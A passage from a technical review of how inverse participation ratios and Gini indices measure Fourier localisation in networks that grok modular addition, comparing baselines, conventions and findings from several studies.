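Four simple networks show that the two procedures measure different things. Each network has 512 neurons and p = 113, with merged frequencies and no constant component.

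| Network | Average IPR per neuron | Gini index of pooled norms |
|---|---|---|
| One frequency per neuron, all 56 used equally | 1 | 0 |
| One frequency per neuron, only 5 used, equally | 1 | 0.91 |
| The same 5 frequencies in every neuron, equally | 0.2 | 0.91 |
| Random weights | 0.035 | 0.01 |

The average IPR measures how specialised the neurons are, while the pooled Gini index measures how few frequencies the whole matrix uses. A network of perfectly specialised neurons can have the same pooled score as a perfectly even spectrum, and a network with only five frequencies can have a low average IPR.

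Trained networks come close to the first two rows. In a study by He and colleagues, 512 neurons were trained on addition modulo 23. Each neuron ended up with one frequency, and together they covered all 11. If the frequencies are assigned at random, the number of neurons per frequency varies slightly and the pooled Gini index is about 0.04, even though every neuron is a pure wave. The main transformer in Nanda and colleagues' study uses five frequencies. For 433 of its 512 neurons, a single frequency explains over 85 per cent of that neuron's variance.

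The choice between the procedures should depend on whether the architecture singles out individual rows. It does not for an embedding matrix, and rotating the rows changes the IPRs but not the pooled norms. Suppose ten rows contain the sines and cosines of five frequencies, with one wave per row and equal power in each. Their average merged IPR is 1. A random rotation among the ten rows lowers it to about 0.33, while the pooled Gini index stays at 0.91. ReLU does single out individual neurons, so the average IPR is informative for them.

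Manning-Coe and colleagues also compute a Gini index of the raw weight magnitudes, without a Fourier transform. This index can move in the opposite direction to Fourier localisation. The magnitudes of Gaussian weights have a Gini index of 0.41, while those of cosines with equal amplitudes have a Gini index of 4/π − 1, or 0.27. Training that turned random Gaussian weights into pure cosines would therefore lower the index while increasing Fourier localisation. In Manning-Coe and colleagues' main experiments, the networks that survived the most pruning had a higher Gini index of raw weights and a lower Fourier IPR.

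### Chance baselines for the IPR

An untrained network has a positive score under every one of these procedures. For independent Gaussian weights, the average IPR has an exact formula.

Let g be a vector of N independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and let R² be the sum of their squares. The IPR depends only on the direction of g, which is independent of its length R. Since Σgᵢ⁴ equals IPR × R⁴, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

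$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IPR}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i g_i^4\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[R^4\right]} = \frac{3N}{N(N+2)} = \frac{3}{N+2}$$

The numerator is 3N because the fourth power of each Gaussian number averages 3. In the denominator, each of the N squared terms contributes 3 and each of the N(N − 1) cross terms contributes 1.

This baseline applies to separate sines and cosines. For a full complex transform of an odd number of real weights, the same argument gives (2N + 1)/(N(N + 2)), or roughly 2/N. Subtracting the mean first simplifies the baselines for odd p to 2/(p + 1) for the complex transform, 3/(p + 1) for sines and cosines, and 4/(p + 1) for merged frequencies.

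The score of a single random vector varies around this average. At p = 113, the sine-and-cosine score has a mean of 0.026 and a standard deviation of about 0.004, so a score of 0.03 is unremarkable for one neuron. The average over 500 independent neurons has a standard deviation of about 0.0002, so an average of 0.03 would be far above chance.

These baselines hold approximately in the Fourier basis even when the weights are not Gaussian, because each Fourier coefficient is a sum of many weights and is therefore nearly Gaussian. The position basis has no such averaging, so its IPR depends on the distribution of the weights. Software often draws initial weights from a uniform distribution, which gives an IPR of about 1.8/N in the position basis, or 0.016 at N = 113. A network initialised this way therefore has a higher IPR in the Fourier basis than in the position basis before training.

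### Chance baselines for the Gini index

The Gini index is the ratio of the average larger value in two independent random draws to the average of a single draw, minus 1. For Gaussian amplitudes, the two draws are the absolute values of a point's coordinates in a plane. The point's direction θ is uniformly random and independent of its distance from the origin, so the distance cancels in the ratio. The larger of |cos θ| and |sin θ| averages 2√2/π, while |cos θ| alone averages 2/π. Their ratio is √2, so the Gini index is √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

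For powers, the larger of cos²θ and sin²θ averages 1/2 + 1/π, while cos²θ averages 1/2. The Gini index is therefore 2/π, or about 0.64.

Merging a sine with its cosine evens out some of the random variation and lowers both the inverse participation ratio and the Gini index. The complex transform gives the same results as merging, since its mirror coefficients are duplicates.

| Random Gaussian weights | Sines and cosines | Merged or complex |
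|---|---|---|
| Amplitudes of one long vector | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Powers of one long vector | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Norms across 128 rows | 0.035 | 0.025 |

Pooled norms have a far lower baseline because each one combines many random entries, which makes the norms nearly equal. The norm of M Gaussian entries has a mean μ close to √M and a standard deviation σ close to 1/√2. For a roughly normal distribution, the Gini index is σ/(μ√π), which gives 1/√(2πM), or 0.035 when M = 128. Merging doubles the number of entries in each norm, so the baseline falls to 0.025.

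Comparing a pooled score with the single-vector baseline can reverse the conclusion. Nanda and colleagues trained some networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. These networks' embeddings have Gini indices of 0.19 to 0.26, below the 0.41 of a single random vector but at least five times the pooled baseline.

The formula also assumes independent entries. Nanda and colleagues score a second matrix, which maps the 512 neurons to the 113 answers. Its entries are not independent because it is the product of two matrices with an inner dimension of only 128. If both factors are random, the sine-and-cosine baseline is about 0.04, but assuming 512 independent entries per norm would give 0.018. Scoring an untrained network gives a baseline without assuming independence.

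### The constant component

A vector of identical weights has only one non-zero Fourier coefficient, at frequency zero. Its IPR is 1, although it contains no wave.

Vectors with a large average can score highly without any periodic structure. For random numbers between 0 and 1, the constant component has about 75 per cent of the power, so the IPR is at least about 0.75², or 0.56. Subtracting the mean lowers the score to chance level. The correction matters most for activations after ReLU, which are never negative.

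A constant component can also lower the IPR of weights that otherwise contain a single wave. If half the power is in the constant and half is in one frequency, the merged IPR is 0.5, and subtracting the mean raises it to 1. Many software packages offer a transform for real data that returns only frequencies from zero up to half the input length. This drops the mirror coefficients but leaves the constant at full power, so the constant counts twice as much relative to the waves. Under this convention, the same weights have an IPR of 0.56 instead of 0.5.

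Subtracting the mean from the output weights is easy to justify, because a constant there adds the same amount to every answer's score and doesn't change which is highest. A constant in the input weights shifts the neuron's total input by the same amount for every number, which can determine whether a ReLU neuron fires. This constant is therefore worth reporting separately, even though it is not part of the wave.

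The IPR used by He and colleagues includes the constant. Nanda and colleagues plot 56 non-constant frequencies but do not specify whether their Gini index also includes the constant. For modular multiplication, *Grokking Modular Polynomials* omits the weight for the input 0, which is different from removing frequency zero. Omitting this weight leaves p − 1 weights, an even number, so the wave that alternates between +1 and −1 has no mirror coefficient and scores 1 even in the complex convention.

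### Dead and muted neurons

Because the IPR does not depend on a vector's size, a neuron that weight decay has shrunk to almost nothing counts as much as any other in the average. Suppose 400 of 500 neurons are pure waves and the other 100 have tiny, random weights. The average merged IPR is 0.81, although every neuron with appreciable weights scores 1.

The IPR is undefined for a neuron whose weights are all zero, because the formula divides zero by zero. Depending on the code, one such neuron can make the average IPR undefined or count as a false zero in it.

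One remedy is to exclude neurons below a stated size, and another is to weight each neuron by its contribution. Manning-Coe and colleagues weight neurons by their share of the layer's total input strength for a physics task, but use a plain average for modular addition. Input size alone is a poor weight for ReLU networks, because doubling a neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights changes its input size but not the network's output. This rescaling doesn't change the product of the input and output norms if the input norm includes the bias.

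Large weights do not guarantee a large contribution. Doshi and colleagues trained networks with BatchNorm, which normalises each neuron's output and then applies a learned multiplier. Neurons with a low IPR remained, and the distribution of scores hardly changed, but the network learned smaller multipliers for those neurons, so they had less effect on the answer. An average IPR computed from the original weights would not reflect their reduced effect.

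### Averages and distributions

A layer in which half the neurons score 0.9 and half score 0.05 has the same average as one in which every neuron scores 0.475. The networks that Doshi and colleagues trained on data with some wrong answers had a high-scoring and a low-scoring group of neurons, and removing the low-scoring group reduced memorisation of the wrong answers.

A histogram can have two peaks even when all the neurons are of one kind. When sines and cosines are counted separately, pure waves with random phases produce peaks near 0.5 and 1, with about 30 per cent scoring below 0.6 and another 30 per cent above 0.9. Merging the sine and cosine at each frequency removes this effect. Random phases cannot explain the two groups that Doshi and colleagues found, because pure waves never score below 0.5 in any of the three conventions.

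Averaging over layers loses information too. In a three-layer network with BatchNorm, Doshi and colleagues found high scores mainly near the output, while many neurons at the input still had low scores. The single curve used by He and colleagues averages input and output weights, so it cannot show such a difference.

### Networks of different sizes

The chance IPR falls sharply as p grows. With merging and mean subtraction, it is 0.33 for p = 11, 0.17 for p = 23 and 0.035 for p = 113. These are realistic sizes; for example, *Grokking Modular Polynomials* uses p = 11 for a task that adds four numbers, so an untrained network on that task scores about a third of the maximum.

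A simple correction puts the scores on a common scale:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\mathrm{IPR} - \text{chance}}{\text{pure wave} - \text{chance}}$$

The corrected score is 0 for an average random vector and 1 for a pure wave. A merged IPR of 0.4 becomes a corrected score of 0.10 at p = 11 and 0.38 at p = 113. All three Fourier conventions give the same corrected score when the mean is removed and phases are averaged.

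For the pooled Gini index, the value expected by chance depends mainly on the number of rows, and the highest possible value depends on the number of frequencies. Nanda and colleagues' embeddings average 0.63 for p = 53 and 0.73 for p = 109, even though the larger networks use more key frequencies. If each network used its key frequencies equally and no others, the averages would be 0.88 and 0.92. The different lengths and numbers of frequencies therefore explain less than half of the 0.10 difference between the measured averages.

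### Reporting a score

1. Name the matrix, the axis of the transform, the order of the inputs and the length of each vector. Transform the weights for separate inputs separately.
2. Subtract each vector's mean and report how much of the power it held.
3. Merge the power at each frequency, or state the score of a pure wave under the convention used.
4. For neurons, show a histogram of IPRs for each layer alongside the average. For an embedding matrix, pool across rows and state whether the Gini index uses norms or their squares.
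5. State the threshold for excluding small neurons and how many fall below it, or give the weighting.
6. Run the same code on several untrained copies of the network and print their average and spread next to the trained score.

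## The inverse participation ratio in networks that learn modular arithmetic

In 2023 Gromov found weights that solve modular addition and consist entirely of cosines. The inverse participation ratio (IPR) of a trained network's weights in the Fourier basis therefore roughly measures how close they are to that solution. Later studies used the IPR to tell neurons apart, and some found structure that it does not detect.

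### Weights that add

Gromov's network has one hidden layer and no biases. Each hidden neuron adds its weight for the first number n to its weight for the second number m and squares the sum. It then multiplies the square by each of its p outgoing weights, one for each possible answer q. The network's answer is the q with the largest total over all neurons.

In the exact solution, a neuron with frequency k has input weights cos A and cos B and outgoing weights cos C, where

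$$A = \frac{2\pi k n}{p} + \varphi_1, \qquad B = \frac{2\pi k m}{p} + \varphi_2, \qquad C = \frac{2\pi k q}{p} + \varphi_3$$

The phases φ₁ and φ₂ are random, and φ₃ must equal φ₁ + φ₂. Squaring the neuron's input gives

$$(\cos A + \cos B)^2 = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2A + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2B + \cos(A+B) + \cos(A-B)$$

Only cos(A + B) depends on the sum n + m. Multiplying it by the outgoing weight cos C produces half of cos(A + B − C) and half of cos(A + B + C). The condition on φ₃ makes the phases in the first of these cancel:

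$$\cos(A+B-C) = \cos\frac{2\pi k (n+m-q)}{p}$$

At the correct answer, this equals 1 for every frequency. At any other answer, it varies with frequency, and the values almost cancel when added. For p = 97, the sum over 48 neurons, one for each frequency, is 48 at the correct answer and −1/2 at every other answer.

Every other term contains a random phase, so these terms tend to cancel between neurons. N cosines with random phases typically add up to about √(N/2), while the useful cosines add up to N at the correct answer. The ratio of the useful sum to the random one therefore grows roughly as the square root of the width. Widening the network adds copies of each frequency with different phases, but no new kind of feature.

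Networks trained by gradient descent come close to this solution. Their weights are periodic, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clusters around zero. The clustering is tighter with AdamW, an optimiser that includes weight decay. Trained networks also reach perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the formula does with random phases, because training can adjust the phases to improve the cancellation.

### The score during training

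Gromov plotted the mean IPR of the first-layer weights during a run with AdamW and described four stages. The IPR first rises slowly and steadily, and its growth speeds up at about the time test accuracy jumps. It then rises quickly and steadily after test accuracy has reached 100 per cent, and levels off once the weights are periodic.

The IPR trends upward from the start, which makes it a candidate progress measure. Its late rise is just as informative. Accuracy depends only on which output is largest, so a network can answer every question correctly while its weights are still far from pure waves and its IPR is only moderate.

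The final inverse participation ratio stays below that of the exact solution, which Gromov shows on the same plot. The exact solution's value is a better reference than the theoretical maximum of 1, because a pure wave scores only 0.5 under some Fourier conventions. Gromov attributes the gap to leftover noise in the weights, and found that more data and longer training reduce it.

### Networks trained on wrong answers

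A rising inverse participation ratio does not show that the concentrated neurons perform the addition. Doshi and colleagues tested whether they do by having networks learn addition modulo 97 and memorise wrong answers at the same time. They trained on half of the 9,409 possible questions and replaced 35 per cent of the training answers with random ones, which made about 1,650 of the 4,700 answers wrong. The network had 500 hidden neurons and the same squaring activation as Gromov's.

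Without regularisation, the network reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy both on unseen questions and on the training set, including the training examples with wrong answers. The histogram of per-neuron IPRs had two peaks, and Doshi and colleagues proposed that the neurons with high IPRs carry out addition while those with low IPRs memorise the wrong answers.

They then removed neurons from the trained network one at a time, in order of IPR, and measured accuracy after each removal. For the corrupted questions, "accuracy" means reproducing the wrong answer from the training set.

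| Order of removal | Unseen questions | Training questions with correct answers | Training questions with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest IPR first | stays high | stays high | falls |
| Highest IPR first | falls | falls | stays high |

When the low-scoring neurons went first, overall training accuracy settled at about 65 per cent, the share of correct answers in the training set.

Removing neurons shows that the two groups do different jobs, which the histogram alone could not establish. The low-scoring neurons might have been idle, with the high-scoring neurons both storing the memorised answers and applying the rule. But removing the low-scoring neurons first destroys the memorised answers before the rule, whereas removing idle neurons would have left those answers intact. Removing neurons in the opposite order destroys the rule first, so the memorised answers are not simply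 more fragile.

Pruning removes a whole neuron, including its phases and the size of its weights, so it shows that the IPR sorts neurons by their role, but not that concentration itself makes a neuron useful.

The two roles are also less separate than they appear from the accuracies. Doshi and colleagues measured the test loss too, which depends on all the outputs, not only the largest. The loss both fell and rose as they removed low-scoring neurons. Removing memorised errors lowers it, but some of these "memorising neurons" also help cancel the unwanted terms that squaring leaves behind, so removing them raises it.

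### Weight decay, dropout and BatchNorm

Doshi and colleagues repeated the experiment with increasing weight decay. With a weight decay of 5, the network memorised only some of the wrong answers. At 15, it memorised none and answered the corrupted training questions with the true sum, so its training accuracy was about 65 per cent while its test accuracy was 100 per cent. As weight decay increased, the IPR histogram shifted towards higher values until the low-IPR group had almost disappeared.

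The intermediate setting gives further evidence that the two groups of neurons compete. Removing its high-scoring neurons increased accuracy on the wrong answers, which the remaining neurons could then determine without interference. The outputs also fit this account, with one peak at the true sum and another at the wrong answer for a corrupted question. The peak at the wrong answer is higher than the other without weight decay, about equal to it at a weight decay of 5, and heavily suppressed at 15.

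With a weight decay of 20, the network learned the rule and then lost it as its weights shrank towards zero. The IPR does not depend on the overall size of a vector, so it cannot be used to detect this kind of failure.

Dropout also shifted the histogram towards higher values. Doshi and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the periodic solution. With 500 neurons and 48 frequencies, it has about ten neurons per frequency and can tolerate losing some of them, whereas a solution that overfits cannot. With very strong dropout, the network learned neither the rule nor all of the exceptions.

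BatchNorm's smaller multipliers for low-scoring neurons also reduced memorisation. Smaller training batches reduced memorisation even without BatchNorm, so the multipliers account for only part of the effect.

### Transformers and deeper networks

In one-layer transformers and three-layer ReLU networks, Doshi and colleagues again found that weight decay reduced memorisation and raised the IPRs of the weights next to the input. The other methods carried over less well. Dropout mostly prevented these networks from learning, and networks with BatchNorm learned the rule but also memorised the wrong answers.

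The evidence here is weaker because the pruning experiments used only the two-layer network. A further problem for transformers is that rotating the embedding matrix changes the IPRs of its rows. Embeddings had higher IPRs in transformers with more attention heads, the components that move information between input positions. This could be because the waves were cleaner, or because the same waves were better aligned with the rows.

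Doshi and colleagues also mislabelled some images in a set of handwritten digits, and weight decay again kept the network from fitting the wrong labels. They did not extend the IPR analysis to this case because the features that generalise are harder to quantify for images.

### Longer sums and polynomials

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* extends the exact solution to sums of S numbers. The neurons raise their input to the power S instead of squaring it, and the outgoing phase equals the sum of all the input phases. Expanding the power produces unwanted terms whose number grows exponentially with S, as does the width needed to cancel them. A network with 5,000 neurons learned to add four numbers modulo 11, and its average IPR rose throughout training, as it did for multiplication.

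Training can fail to find a wave-based solution even when one exists. Networks trained on (4n + m²)³ modulo 97 reached 100 per cent test accuracy, but adding the term nm to the polynomial reduced this to 2.3 per cent. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* assembled larger networks from the exact solutions for products and sums. These networks were 100 per cent accurate on polynomials such as 2n⁴m + n²m² + 3nm³, which standard networks fail to learn from examples. A low IPR after training on such a task is therefore no evidence that the task lacks a localised solution.

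The boundary between learnable and unlearnable polynomials is not entirely sharp. Subtracting m from (5n³ + 2m⁴)² reduced test accuracy from 100 to 72 per cent at p = 97, and to under 3 per cent at p = 23.

Even a perfect solution can have an average IPR well below 1. For the task (n + m)², the input weights can be ordinary waves, but the outgoing weight for an answer q has to combine the wave's values at both square roots of q. These outgoing weights have a flat spectrum in the ordinary Fourier basis, like the first-layer weights for n² + m². At p = 97, the merged IPRs of the neuron's three vectors are 1, 1 and 0.02, which average 0.67. The average alone doesn't show that one layer needs a different ordering.

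### Grokked and steadily trained networks

Manning-Coe and colleagues asked whether grokking leads to different features from steady learning, in which test accuracy rises soon after training accuracy. They trained ReLU networks on 70 per cent of the questions in addition modulo 113. With the same architecture and data, multiplying the initial weights by a large factor produced grokking, and multiplying them by a small factor produced steady learning.

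Heat maps showed neurons dominated by single frequencies in both sets of networks, and the mean IPRs were similar, at 0.43 with grokking and 0.53 without. Manning-Coe and colleagues conclude from this that the features are the same. The IPRs alone support only the narrower conclusion that the weights are about equally concentrated, because the IPR does not measure which frequencies a neuron uses or how the neurons fit together. The scores are evidence against the idea that the long delay in grokking produces cleaner waves, since the networks that learned without grokking scored higher.

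In the grokking runs, the IPR rose throughout the plateau in test accuracy, as in Gromov's experiment. Manning-Coe and colleagues found no such hidden progress on a second task, classifying simulated magnets as ordered or disordered. The relevant feature in that task was the magnet's energy, and the neurons' correlation with it stayed flat until test accuracy rose. The gradual development seen before grokking in modular addition therefore need not occur in other tasks.

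Manning-Coe and colleagues also measured how many small weights they could set to zero without losing accuracy. This compressibility peaked soon after the plateau, at 67 per cent above its final level in the grokking runs, then declined as the IPR continued to rise. The decline makes sense if the weights were becoming purer cosine waves, because a cosine has few entries near zero and so few weights that can be deleted individually.

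In networks trained with ten times the weight decay and small initial weights, removing 95 per cent of the weights reduced accuracy by 5 per cent. The mean IPR of these networks was lower by almost a factor of ten, which Manning-Coe and colleagues interpret as the breakdown of the Fourier representation. This is plausible because, by the uncertainty principle, a vector with few non-zero entries must spread over many frequencies. But neurons with tiny weights could also lower the mean. If 5 per cent of neurons were pure waves with an IPR of 0.5 and the rest had tiny random weights with an IPR of 0.02, the mean would be about 0.04, also a drop of about a factor of ten. A histogram of IPR against neuron size would distinguish the two explanations.

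### How one frequency comes to dominate

In the equations of Wang and colleagues, a frequency with a favourable start outgrows the others in its neuron. For a network with a squaring activation and small initial weights, trained on every possible question, He and colleagues derived how the phases contribute to this. Their network uses the same input weights for both numbers, so Gromov's phase condition requires the output phase to be twice the input phase.

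For one frequency in one neuron, let a be the size of the input wave, b the size of the output wave, and D the misalignment, meaning twice the input phase minus the output phase. Early in training,

$$\frac{da}{dt} \approx 2p\,ab\cos D, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} \approx p\,a^2\cos D, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} \approx -p\left(4b - \frac{a^2}{b}\right)\sin D$$

When D is near zero, cos D is near 1 and both waves grow, each at a rate that increases with their sizes. For waves of equal initial size, the last equation drives D towards zero, and larger waves align faster. Because alignment and growth reinforce each other, the frequency with the best combination of initial size and alignment soon outgrows the rest, which raises the neuron's IPR.

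He and colleagues then trained ReLU networks on 75 per cent of the questions for p = 23, with weight decay, and tracked the IPR and the misalignment separately. They divide the run into three stages. The network first memorises the training set with a noisy mixture of frequencies. Next, the dominant frequencies keep growing while weight decay removes the weaker ones, and the test loss drops sharply. After about step 10,000, weight decay is the main influence and test accuracy climbs slowly towards 100 per cent.

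Even when every neuron in a network has an IPR of 1, the correct answer's lead over wrong answers can be large or small. For inputs x and y, He and colleagues show that even an ideal set of neurons produces false peaks at 2x and 2y modulo p, half as high as the peak at x + y. The false peaks stay that low only if every frequency is present and the phases within each frequency balance. When He and colleagues restricted the frequencies or made the phases uneven, keeping the number of neurons the same, the correct answer's lead shrank.

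He and colleagues also explain why an analysis based on squaring applies to ReLU. Any function is the sum of an even part, which is the same for x and −x, and an odd part, which changes sign. For ReLU these are |x|/2 and x/2, and the odd part cancels across neurons with balanced phases, leaving the even part. When they replaced ReLU in a trained network with |x|, x² or x⁴, without further training, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. With x or x³, which have no even part, it fell to about 4 per cent, which is chance level for 23 possible answers.

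### Square waves

The IPR is highest when a neuron's weights follow a cosine, but a cosine is not always the best waveform for the task. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained ReLU networks with 256 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97 and found input weights close to square waves. Most weights were near one positive or one negative value, with intermediate values only where the wave changed sign. The outgoing weights were also periodic, with the same dominant frequency.

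A square wave of frequency k is a sum of cosines at k, 3k, 5k and the other odd multiples, called harmonics, with amplitudes in proportion to 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on. The power at harmonic j is therefore proportional to 1/j². The sum of 1/j² over all odd j is π²/8, so each harmonic's share of the power is 8/(π²j²). The fundamental, at frequency k, has about 81 per cent. With the power at each frequency merged,

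$$\mathrm{IPR} = \sum_{j\ \mathrm{odd}} \left(\frac{8}{\pi^2 j^2}\right)^2 = \frac{64}{\pi^4}\cdot\frac{\pi^4}{96} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The effective number of frequencies is 1.5. At p = 97, harmonics above the highest frequency fold back onto lower ones, but the inverse participation ratio is still 0.67 to two decimal places.

A noisy cosine can have about the same IPR as a square wave, although only the square wave is perfectly regular. If 81 per cent of the power is in one frequency and the other 19 per cent is random noise across the rest, the IPR is about 0.66. The IPR ignores the order of the coefficients, so it does not show whether the remaining power is at 3k and 5k, which is what distinguishes the square wave from the noisy cosine.

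With ReLU, square input waves work better than cosines, even though they have a lower inverse participation ratio. Swaroop built networks directly from ideal waves with random phases. With 128 neurons, square input waves and cosine output waves gave 79.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.8 per cent for cosines throughout. With square waves, the total input to a ReLU neuron is always 2, 0 or −2, so the neuron fires only when both waves are positive. With a squaring activation and 64 neurons, cosines throughout did better, reaching 95.6 per cent compared with 80.2 per cent for the version with square input waves.

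Trained weights are not ideal square waves. In Swaroop's widest networks, the amplitudes at 3k and 5k were 0.22 and 0.07 of the fundamental, well below the 1/3 and 1/5 of an ideal square wave. Counting only these three frequencies, the IPR would be about 0.90. Other low multiples of k had amplitudes of 0.04 to 0.06. If every remaining frequency were at that level, the IPR would fall to between roughly 0.7 and 0.8. Faint power across many frequencies would then lower the IPR more than the harmonics do, so an IPR below 1 can't be attributed to square waves without checking the spectrum.

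It is unclear how common square waves are. He and colleagues trained ReLU networks and found that cosines fit the weights almost perfectly. For that comparison they used p = 23 and trained on every question, while Swaroop trained on 30 per cent of the questions with strong weight decay. Neither study isolates the cause of the difference, though Swaroop tested five activation functions and only ReLU produced square waves.

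### Phases

The IPR depends on the power at each frequency, not on its phase. If we replace every output phase φ₃ in Gromov's exact solution with a random one, each weight vector is still a pure wave with a merged IPR of 1, the maximum. But cos(A + B − C) now has a random phase as well, so the useful terms cancel along with the unwanted ones, and accuracy drops to chance.

Swaroop examined ReLU networks at the moment they first reached 99 per cent accuracy on the training set, when their test accuracy was still zero. Swaroop kept only each neuron's dominant frequency and the phases of its three weight vectors, then replaced the weights with ideal waves that had those frequencies and phases. The waves were square for the inputs and cosine for the outputs, all of equal size, and the rebuilt networks had no biases. They answered 85 per cent of the unseen questions correctly.

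A concentration score would hardly have picked out these neurons. Swaroop's own score divides a neuron's largest Fourier amplitude by its average one and counts the neuron as periodic if the result is above 7.5. At this checkpoint no neuron passed, and the layer's average score was 2.57, slightly above the average of about 2.4 expected from Gaussian random weights.

The evidence came from comparing the weight vectors with one another. In 16 per cent of neurons, all three weight vectors had the same strongest frequency, which would happen by chance in about 0.04 per cent, given 48 possible frequencies. The output phases were also already correlated with the sums of the input phases. The IPR is calculated for each vector separately, so the average of a neuron's three scores does not show whether the vectors peak at the same frequency.

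The equations of He and colleagues suggest why phases can align so early. For a frequency whose input and output waves start at the same small size, they derive

$$\sin D = \frac{\sin D_0}{R\,(2R^2 - 1)}$$

where D₀ is the initial misalignment and R is the factor by which the output wave has grown. A misalignment of 90 degrees falls below 6 degrees by the time R reaches about 1.8. If one of 48 equal frequencies grew by that factor while the others stayed the same, the merged IPR would rise only from 0.021 to 0.023. The derivation assumes a squaring activation and one frequency per neuron at the start, so for Swaroop's ReLU networks it offers a plausible explanation but not a proof.

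Label noise produced an even larger gap between a network and its rebuilt version. With 30 per cent of the training answers wrong, Swaroop's networks ended training with a test accuracy of 0.4 per cent, below the 1 per cent expected from guessing. Rebuilding them from their frequencies and phases raised test accuracy to 95.8 per cent. Doshi and colleagues' network generalised despite a similar share of wrong answers, but it had more training data and used squared error instead of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Doshi and colleagues found that training with cross-entropy requires much more regularisation to cope with wrong labels.

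Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm the network already contains. The rebuilding procedure does not create the answer by itself, since it gives chance accuracy on random weights. But it helps a great deal by removing every weaker frequency, making all the neurons equally strong and imposing the right shape of wave. When Swaroop kept the amplitudes and biases the network had learned by the 99 per cent checkpoint, accuracy was 55 per cent instead of 85. The frequencies and phases needed for addition are largely present at that point, but the network does not yet combine them in a way that gives correct answers to new questions.

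A test based on phases also relies on assumptions. Networks with the activation function tanh reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, but the rebuilt versions reached only 0.8 per cent. In many of the original networks' neurons, the output phase differs from the sum of the input phases by half a cycle. Biases may explain both results. Tanh is an odd function, so it has no squared term around zero. A bias gives it one, whose sign depends on the sign of the bias. Reversing the sign of this term has the same effect as shifting the output wave by half a cycle. If so, the rebuilding procedure, which sets the biases to zero, would remove the term that performs the addition.

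## The Gini index in transformers that learn modular addition

Swaroop's ReLU networks had most of the frequencies and phases they needed for addition before they could solve problems outside the training set. Nanda and colleagues had found a similar delay in transformers in 2023 and tracked the Gini index through it. The index rose slowly for thousands of epochs. Most of the increase came late, while weight decay was removing what the network had memorised.

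### How the transformer adds

The network takes the sequence "a b =" as input and outputs its answer at the equals sign. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs for p = 113, with a weight decay of 1. Every step used the whole training set, so one epoch was one step. Test accuracy approached 100 per cent after about 10,000 epochs.

The finished network treats each number as an angle. For a frequency k, the embedding supplies the cosine and sine of 2πka/p, and does the same for b. The attention heads and neurons multiply these waves to get

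$$\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b)}{p} = \cos\frac{2\pi ka}{p}\cos\frac{2\pi kb}{p} - \sin\frac{2\pi ka}{p}\sin\frac{2\pi kb}{p}$$

and the matching sine. The outgoing weights combine the results with waves in the candidate answer c. Each frequency then contributes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) to the score of c, as in Gromov's network, and this equals 1 at the correct answer.

The network uses five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would barely separate some wrong answers from the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a multiple of 113. At frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves rules it out. A network with one frequency would have a higher Gini index over the 56 frequencies (0.98, against 0.91 for five equal ones) but would be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

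### Two matrices, two scores

Nanda and colleagues compute the pooled Gini index for two matrices. For the embedding, each Fourier component's norm combines all 128 rows.

The other matrix is the neuron-to-logit map, the product of the two matrices that follow the neurons. A logit is the score the network gives a candidate answer before it converts the scores to probabilities, and the map shows how much each neuron raises or lowers each logit. For this matrix, the Fourier transform runs over the 113 answers and the norm over the 512 neurons. The map leaves out a connection that bypasses the neurons, but removing that connection did not change the network's accuracy.

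The neuron-to-logit map is concentrated on fewer frequencies than the embedding. The embedding has sizeable norms at six frequencies, one of which plays little part in the rest of the network. In the neuron-to-logit map, only the five key frequencies stand out, and what remains after subtracting them has less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix's norm. Nanda and colleagues list the Gini indices of both matrices for 27 other networks, and the neuron-to-logit map has the higher index in every case.

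### Restricted and excluded loss

Neither index shows whether the network's answers depend on the key frequencies. For that, Nanda and colleagues edit the logits directly.

The logits for one candidate answer form a 113 × 113 table, with a row for each a and a column for each b. A two-dimensional Fourier transform splits this table into 12,769 components, each the product of a wave in a and a wave in b. Each key frequency accounts for four of them (cosine or sine in a, times cosine or sine in b), so the five key frequencies account for 20.

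*Restricted loss* is the loss after setting every component to zero except the constant and the parts of those 20 that depend on a + b. If it is low, the key frequencies are enough to give good answers. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data after removing only the key frequencies. If it is high, the network needs the key frequencies even for examples it was trained on.

Excluded loss can distinguish the two solutions because memorisation does not concentrate power at particular frequencies. Changing the logit for one pair (a, b) adds a spike to the table, and a spike has equal power at every frequency. The 20 key components contain only 20/12,769 (0.16 per cent) of that power, so removing them barely changes a memorised answer.

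Nanda and colleagues also describe a version of excluded loss that does not require knowing the key frequencies. It computes the loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and takes the largest. Its curves look broadly the same as those of the original version.

### Three phases

| Phase | Epochs | Training and test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
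| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | training loss falls, test loss stays high | high | falls | almost flat |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | both flat | starts to fall | rises | rises slowly |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | test loss drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off | rises sharply |

During the 8,000 epochs of the middle phase, the excluded loss rises, which shows that the network relies increasingly on the key frequencies to answer training questions. Nanda and colleagues also measured accuracy with all the other frequencies removed, and it improved before the intact network's accuracy did. The network could already generalise to some extent, but the memorised solution masked this ability.

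The sum of squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and steeply during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues conclude that weight decay first pushes the network towards the Fourier solution, which fits the data with smaller weights, and then removes the memorised solution. In a run without weight decay, the excluded loss never rose and the network did not grok.

### Why the Gini index lags

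An untrained embedding has roughly the same norm at every frequency. This is enough for memorising, which only requires the network to distinguish the numbers. As the circuit forms, the norms at the key frequencies rise above this background, but the background remains.

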